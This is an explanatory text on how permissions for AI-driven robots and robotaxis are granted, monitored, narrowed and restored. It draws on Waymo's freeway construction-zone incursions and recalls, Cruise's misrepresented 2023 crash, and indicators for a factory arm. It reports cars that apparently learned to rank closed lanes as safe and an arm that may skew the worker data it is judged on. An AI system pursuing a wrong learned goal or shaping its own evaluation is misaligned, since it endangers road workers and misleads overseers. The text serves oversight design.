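Usually no public authority approves a robot arm before it starts work in a factory. Instead, the integrator assesses and reduces the risks of every task that brings people near the arm, including cleaning it, restarting it and clearing a jam. The integrator has to redo part of this work for the night shift, because a worker who clears a jam at 3 a.m. has nobody nearby to help.

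In the European Union, new machines must meet the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027. There is no transition period, so manufacturers will use the old directive until the day before, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that need an outside assessor. Two concern machine learning: safety components whose behaviour evolves as they learn, and machines with such a system built in. For those machines, the assessor examines only that system.

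Whether outside assessment is compulsory depends on whether the learning part performs a safety function. If the arm learned how far to stay from each worker, and nothing else protected them, an outside body would have to assess that learning. In the night-shift design, a fixed monitor keeps people safe and the arm learns only what they want, so the compulsory assessment would probably not cover goal inference. Separating the monitor from the learning part is good engineering, but it also leaves the least understood part of the robot outside that assessment. The Commission can add categories to the list after weighing evidence such as accident records, so people may have to get hurt before it does. The EU also amended its AI Act in 2026, so the manufacturer has to establish separately which of that law's duties apply to the arm and when they start.

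| Regime | Who decides | Evidence it requires | Evidence it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | One country's approval authority, on behalf of others too | Management audit, three kinds of test, safety case, monitoring in service | A measured injury rate below a set limit |
| UN global technical regulation | Each country, through its own process | Much the same | Much the same |
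| California | The DMV, and the utilities commission for taxi services | Test miles at two stages and a safety case | Enough miles to measure how often the cars injure people |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer, with an outside body for learned safety functions | Proof that the machine meets health and safety requirements | Outside checks on learned goals that no safety function depends on |
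| Factory installation | The integrator and the employer | Risk assessment, measured forces and distances | Whether the robot has understood what workers want |

The factory can fill the gap in the last two rows itself. It could pay an outside assessor to examine the goal-inference branch, give her the failed trials as well as the successful ones, and make her acceptance a condition of the night shift. Car regulators could ask for something similar. None of the rules for road vehicles specifically requires a company to show what its car has learned to treat as safe, so a reviewer of the freeway taxi's safety case should ask for evidence that the taxi doesn't treat stopping in a lane as safe.

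## Widening, narrowing and withdrawing the permission

Permission rests on evidence collected before the robot starts work. Once working, the robot meets situations that nobody tested, so whoever grants the permission also needs a way to widen, narrow or withdraw it. Waymo's driverless taxis went through all three changes within about a year, on the kind of road that the taxi company in the running case wants to use.

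### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September.

Waymo described what went wrong in the spring in a filing with the federal regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. An internal committee began reviewing the six events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. One passenger told CBS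 News that his car sped up as it approached the lights and signs.

The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,871 cars. Waymo owns them all, so the recall was just a software update, which began on 16 June. The cars started returning to freeways on 25 June, though Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) was published on 29 July.

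According to the filing, the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a performance failure, while the second is closer to a wrong goal, because a car could detect every cone and still rank the closed lane as the better choice. The update dealt with both causes and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. The filing describes these changes but contains no test results.

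The incursions resumed in the autumn. Waymo counted 11 between 1 October and its next recall, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles cited incidents on 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars drove into a construction zone. In the second, a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo narrowed its cars' operating area on 6 November to keep them away from closed lanes, but on 9 November three cars drove into lanes coned off for roadworks.

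On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order restricted both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides in all other cities the same day but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed another recall, covering nearly 4,500 cars, and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In early December, FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* mentioned the withdrawal but did not report a return to freeways.

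### A good record and a recurring hazard

Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the recent construction-zone encounters, and that its cars have a good safety record overall. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* supports the second point with an analysis of federal data showing that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the construction-zone incursions kept happening. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that the latest incursions followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

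Both can be right, because a crash record covers only harm that has already happened, and most of Waymo's record comes from city streets. Eleven incursions without a collision are weak evidence that incursions are safe. The method used for clean miles rules out only a collision risk above about 24% per incursion. Even that figure may be too low, because incursions on the same day may have happened at the same closure, which would make them hardly separate trials.

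The people at risk are also a small, identifiable group. A taxi's good record at intersections does not protect road workers. A fleet that substantially raised the risk to them would fail Koopman's constraints, however many other injuries it prevented.

The June update may still have helped. Waymo's filing lists 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, compared with 11 in roughly six weeks from 1 October, when it had more cars and served another city. Outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period. But the DMV did not need to know this to conclude that the hazard remained.

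### Why the remedy was a smaller domain

Until April 2026, the DMV could formally penalize a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV can now also reduce a company's fleet, operational domain or hours, or require a person in the car. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to choose in November between stopping Waymo's driverless service throughout California and taking no formal action. Instead, it barred the driverless service from the roads where the fault was dangerous and let it continue in cities. Waymo says its city service provides over half a million trips a week across all its markets.

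On 6 November, Waymo tried a smaller restriction, similar to banning the cars only from freeway sections with roadworks, but it failed within three days. A domain boundary works only if the robot, or somebody directing it, can identify the boundary, and these cars had trouble recognising closed lanes. They can, however, reliably identify freeways from their maps.

The draft permission for the taxi has the same weakness. It excludes roadworks but doesn't specify how the taxi will identify them. The company could close a section to its taxis whenever the road authority has planned work there, and close every section if the authority's data feed goes down. These rules wouldn't cover cones that police put out after a crash, so the company also has to show that the taxi can recognise closures that haven't been reported to it.

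The restriction could change routes, lengthen rides and affect prices, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes. It also moves trips onto city streets, where people crash more often per mile. At Waymo's own rate there, a million diverted miles would result in about 0.7 injury crashes, or about four if the riders switched to average human drivers. The restriction seems justified for now, because one taxi hitting a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people. But its drawbacks add up with every month it lasts, so there is good reason to decide early what evidence would end it.

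### Indicators that change before anyone is hurt

Besides crashes and injuries, a fleet operator can track early indicators such as near misses and risky driving. A European Commission paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested two such indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, and the time left before a collision at current speeds would do so 83.2% of the time.

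That is of limited use for a single car because crashes are so rare. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of the stretches of driving that end in a crash but also goes off in 20% of the others. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, there will be 25,000 false alarms for each real one, far too many to stop the car each time. But if a fleet's average following distance shrinks after a software update, its operator has a clear reason to investigate.

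California's new rules replace disengagement reports, which covered cases where the automation switched off or a test driver took over, with more specific ones. Companies must report every time a driverless car stops in an active lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it, and must say how long it was there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. This would help to reveal a taxi that had learned to treat stopping as safe. During testing, companies must also report hard braking and system failures that made a test driver take over.

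A car that drives smoothly between two cones into a closed lane might not appear in any of these reports, because it doesn't brake hard, get stuck or hit anything. A police officer who sees it can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review as a clear danger. However, this depends on an officer being there. A company should therefore choose its indicators from the hazards in its own safety case and count each one against the number of chances the car had to get it wrong. For example, "two incursions in 4,000 closures passed" is much more informative than "two incursions this month."

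### Signs that the arm is misreading people

The equivalent danger for the factory arm is that its estimates of what workers want become less accurate over time. This may happen because the factory hires new people or changes the product, or because the arm learns from worker behavior that it has itself influenced. Its physical limits would still work, so the injury log could stay empty while unwanted parts piled up on the benches.

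| Indicator | What a change may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections per 100 deliveries | A rise suggests the arm has the wrong goal for somebody | Workers may stop correcting an arm that never learns |
| Pushes that fit no listed goal | Something that matters to workers is missing from the list | One annoyed worker can produce most of them |
| Predictions of choices where the candidate goals disagree | A fall suggests a wrong goal or a wrong β | The arm may influence the choices it predicts |
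| Parts that workers send back or leave unused | The arm may have learned that more is always better | A change in the production schedule has the same effect |
| Fitted β for each worker | A fall suggests tiredness, or a goal the arm doesn't know about | Small samples make it jump about |

Predictions are the easiest to turn into a threshold. If the arm's model is right and β is 1, a worker choosing between the two cart routes should make the predicted choice about 88% of the time. Over 100 such choices, a correct model would get 80 or fewer right less than 2% of the time. If the true rate had fallen to 70%, the arm would almost certainly get 80 or fewer right. The factory could use 80 as its threshold, as long as it counts only choices where the goals predict different actions.

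To stop the arm from influencing its own test, the factory can have workers fetch their own parts on a few randomly chosen occasions. It can then compare their choices with what the arm would have brought. It should also ask workers about any problems, which they can explain in a minute, because a worker who has given up on pushing the arm away will look satisfied in the log.

### Automatic demotion or a human decision

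When an indicator crosses its threshold, the permission can narrow automatically or stay in place until somebody decides. Waymo's timeline supports automatic narrowing for some events. The committee's review began nine days after the first incursion in Phoenix, and five more cars made the same mistake on the eighth. In the autumn, the DMV issued its order six days after the incursion on 5 November, and three more cars entered closed lanes in between. A rule that suspended freeway driving after any entry into a closed lane, pending a review, might have prevented the later entries, provided that the company detected the first one promptly.

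A threshold of one occurrence suits an event that should practically never happen. Waymo responded almost that quickly to flooding. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, an empty car encountered an impassable flooded road on 20 April, and the company changed its operations the same day.

A threshold of one would produce constant false alarms for common events. Suppose workers normally correct the robot arm an average of twice a shift, at random, and the factory brings back the supervisor for the next shift whenever corrections in a shift reach a set number.

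| Corrections that bring back the supervisor | False alarms at the normal rate | Chance of detecting a tripled rate within one shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One shift in 19 | 71% |
| 6 | One shift in 60 | 55% |
| 8 | One shift in about 900 | 26% |

Five looks like the best choice. The false alarms would cost the factory about 5% of what it saves by not having a supervisor, and the supervised shift gives engineers a chance to see what is wrong. But if the factory watched 20 independent indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per shift, about one shift in five would have at least one false alarm. The factory should therefore let only a few indicators withdraw the permission automatically and have an engineer review the rest each week.

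The balance is different for a taxi fleet, where a false alarm could strand thousands of passengers or send them to human drivers. An automatic rule could suspend service on one freeway section or in one city for a few hours, and a duty officer could then widen the restriction or end it. In the worst arrangement, a manager who is responsible for the number of rides must also approve every restriction.

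| Event | Immediate effect | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The arm breaks a speed or force limit | It stops work everywhere | An engineer and the outside assessor |
| Corrections or predictions cross their threshold | A supervisor returns for the next shift | The safety engineer |
| A taxi enters a closed lane | The fleet leaves that city's freeways | The safety board, which also informs the regulator |
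| A taxi stops in a lane without needing to | That section closes to the fleet | The duty officer |
| An indicator moves in the wrong direction but stays below its threshold | None | An engineer, at the weekly review |

Setting the thresholds in advance also protects the company, because it then knows how it could lose the permission. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, California's rules let the DMV revoke a permit for an "unreasonable risk" without defining the term. A regulator needs some discretion for events nobody foresaw, but it could still publish thresholds for foreseeable ones, such as driving into roadworks.

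Anyone, including the worker at the bench, should be able to narrow a permission in an emergency. Widening it again should always require a human decision.

### Cruise and the cost of hiding the evidence

Decisions to widen, narrow or withdraw a permission depend on honest reporting, because the company collects most of the evidence. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permission in 2023 partly because of what it showed the regulator. That August, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly, the Department of Motor Vehicles had no formal power to reduce a fleet at that time, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its own.

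On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise faced claims that it had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. The DMV withdrew its driverless permits, and Cruise never got them back. General Motors later stopped funding the service.

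The dragging was a serious fault, but engineers might have been able to correct it. A regulator that can't trust a company's account can't judge whether a correction worked, so it can hardly use a limited restriction. The DMV could agree to halve the fleet in August because it still had some reason to believe what Cruise reported.

Penalties have to make reporting an incident a better choice for a company than hiding it. Suppose a company that reports an incident is barred from the freeway for a month, and one in four hidden incidents is discovered. Hiding incidents is then the better financial choice unless the penalty for getting caught is worse than four months off the freeway. Regulators can encourage reporting by punishing concealment heavily, treating prompt reports leniently, or making hidden incidents easier to discover. Police notices and passengers' videos help reveal them. A video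 of the Highway Patrol incident on 6 November circulated widely before the DMV announced its order.

### What restores a permission

In California, a company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the cause. The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, CBS News reports. The DMV has not announced how much evidence would be enough.

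Test miles are a poor measure of how often a self-driving car enters road closures. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires at least 25,000 test miles, and an updated safety case, before a company changes the operational parameters of a car's deployment permit. If a test car passed a closure every 100 miles, it would pass 250 closures in 25,000 miles. Even if it entered none of them, that would rule out only rates above 1.2%, or about one closure in 80. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the company would need 3,000 passes without an entry. Fifty test cars that each passed four closures a night, with trained drivers ready to take over, could make that many passes in 15 nights.

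The test closures must include layouts that the engineers didn't use to develop the fix. The company must also explain why its earlier tests missed the problem. Waymo presumably believed in June that its update worked, so the November incursions cast doubt on its testing methods as well as its cars. Restoring the permission a second time should therefore require stronger evidence than the first, preferably including some collected by an outsider.

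The permission can then be restored in stages. The taxi company might start with ten cars in daylight on two freeway sections, add night driving after a set number of closures handled without problems, and increase the number of cars last.

International rules on this are less developed. The United Kingdom has pointed out, in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, that the new UN rules for driverless cars do not cover switching a system back on after a fault has cleared. The European Commission has proposed explicitly linking problems found on the road to a review of the approval. In the United States, NHTSA may add a chapter on work zones to its voluntary guidance, but it is taking comments on the proposed topics until July 2027.

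### When new software needs new evidence

A fix is also a change, and it can fail or cause new problems. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then set off again while the buses' lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after the company said it had deployed the update.

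Corrections can also go too far. The June update raised the priority of construction zones relative to other hazards. Too large an increase could make a car brake hard for a single stray cone in the fast lane, so engineers need to test for overreaction as well as the original mistake.

Both draft permissions lapse with any new release, even one that fixes something dangerous. If the company had to finish months of tests before installing such a fix, it would keep running the faulty version in the meantime. It should instead install the fix at once under a narrower permission that is widened as evidence arrives.

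| Change | Fresh evidence | Permission until then |
|---|---|---|
| Wording on the arm's display | Replayed logs in which every decision is identical | Unchanged, renewed the same day |
| How the arm estimates goals | A new β, and predictions where the goals disagree | Supervised |
| The arm's scanner, brakes or safety monitor | New stopping and force tests, and a revised safety case | None near people |
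| How the taxi ranks hazards | Closures, police scenes, stray objects and trips to the shoulder | City streets, if the tests for those pass |
| An urgent fix for the taxi | Tests for the fault and for overcorrection | The old domain without the roads where the fault was dangerous |

Sorting changes this way depends on engineers knowing which parts of the software each change affects. This is harder to know with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a path. Japan has proposed that the UN group consider special requirements for these systems, partly because the root cause of an accident is difficult to find. Retraining such a model to handle cones better could change how it treats cyclists, so any retraining should require repeating the full set of tests.

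### Ending a permission in mid-task

A robot may be in the middle of a task when its permission ends. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) points out that stopping a physical action halfway can create new risks, and that a withdrawn permission differs from a fault or a hazard. The factory arm might be able to finish its next ten deliveries safely, but it no longer has permission to make them. It now needs permission only to reach an exit state that engineers have approved in advance.

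| What the arm is doing | What freezing would cause | Approved exit |
|---|---|---|
| Driving along the aisle | A blocked aisle or fire exit | Drive slowly to the nearest marked bay and stop |
| Lifting a part from storage | A heavy part left hanging | Lower the part, let go and retract |
| Reaching across a bench | An arm left in the worker's space | Withdraw slowly by the way it came |
| Handing over a part | A worker and a robot both holding it | Keep still until she has taken it or let go, then withdraw |

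The protective stop overrides all of these. If someone is caught or comes too close, the arm must stop at once, regardless of its permissions for bays and shelves. Some factories already have suitable exits in the standard machine states their control systems use, or in valves and brakes that move to a set position when power fails. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check which actions these exits cover.

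The withdrawal also has to reach the motors. If the factory sends it over a wireless link and the link is down, the arm will keep working. A safer design gives the arm a permission that lasts five seconds and renews it continually, so that the permission expires if the link is lost. In that time, an arm moving at 0.8 metres a second could travel four metres before it began its exit. The log should record how long each withdrawal took to arrive and who approved the exit.

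A taxi fleet needs the same planning on a larger scale. California requires companies to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an emergency message from officials. A taxi at 65 miles an hour covers more than two miles in two minutes. If a taxi loses permission to use freeways during a trip, it should take the next safe exit and finish the trip on city streets.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. Random withdrawals alone will mostly test the easy cases. If a delivery takes a minute and the handover lasts two seconds, about three of 100 random withdrawals will fall during a handover, and there is a 3% chance that none will. Engineers should add tests at the moments that worry them most, starting with when a worker has a hand on the part.
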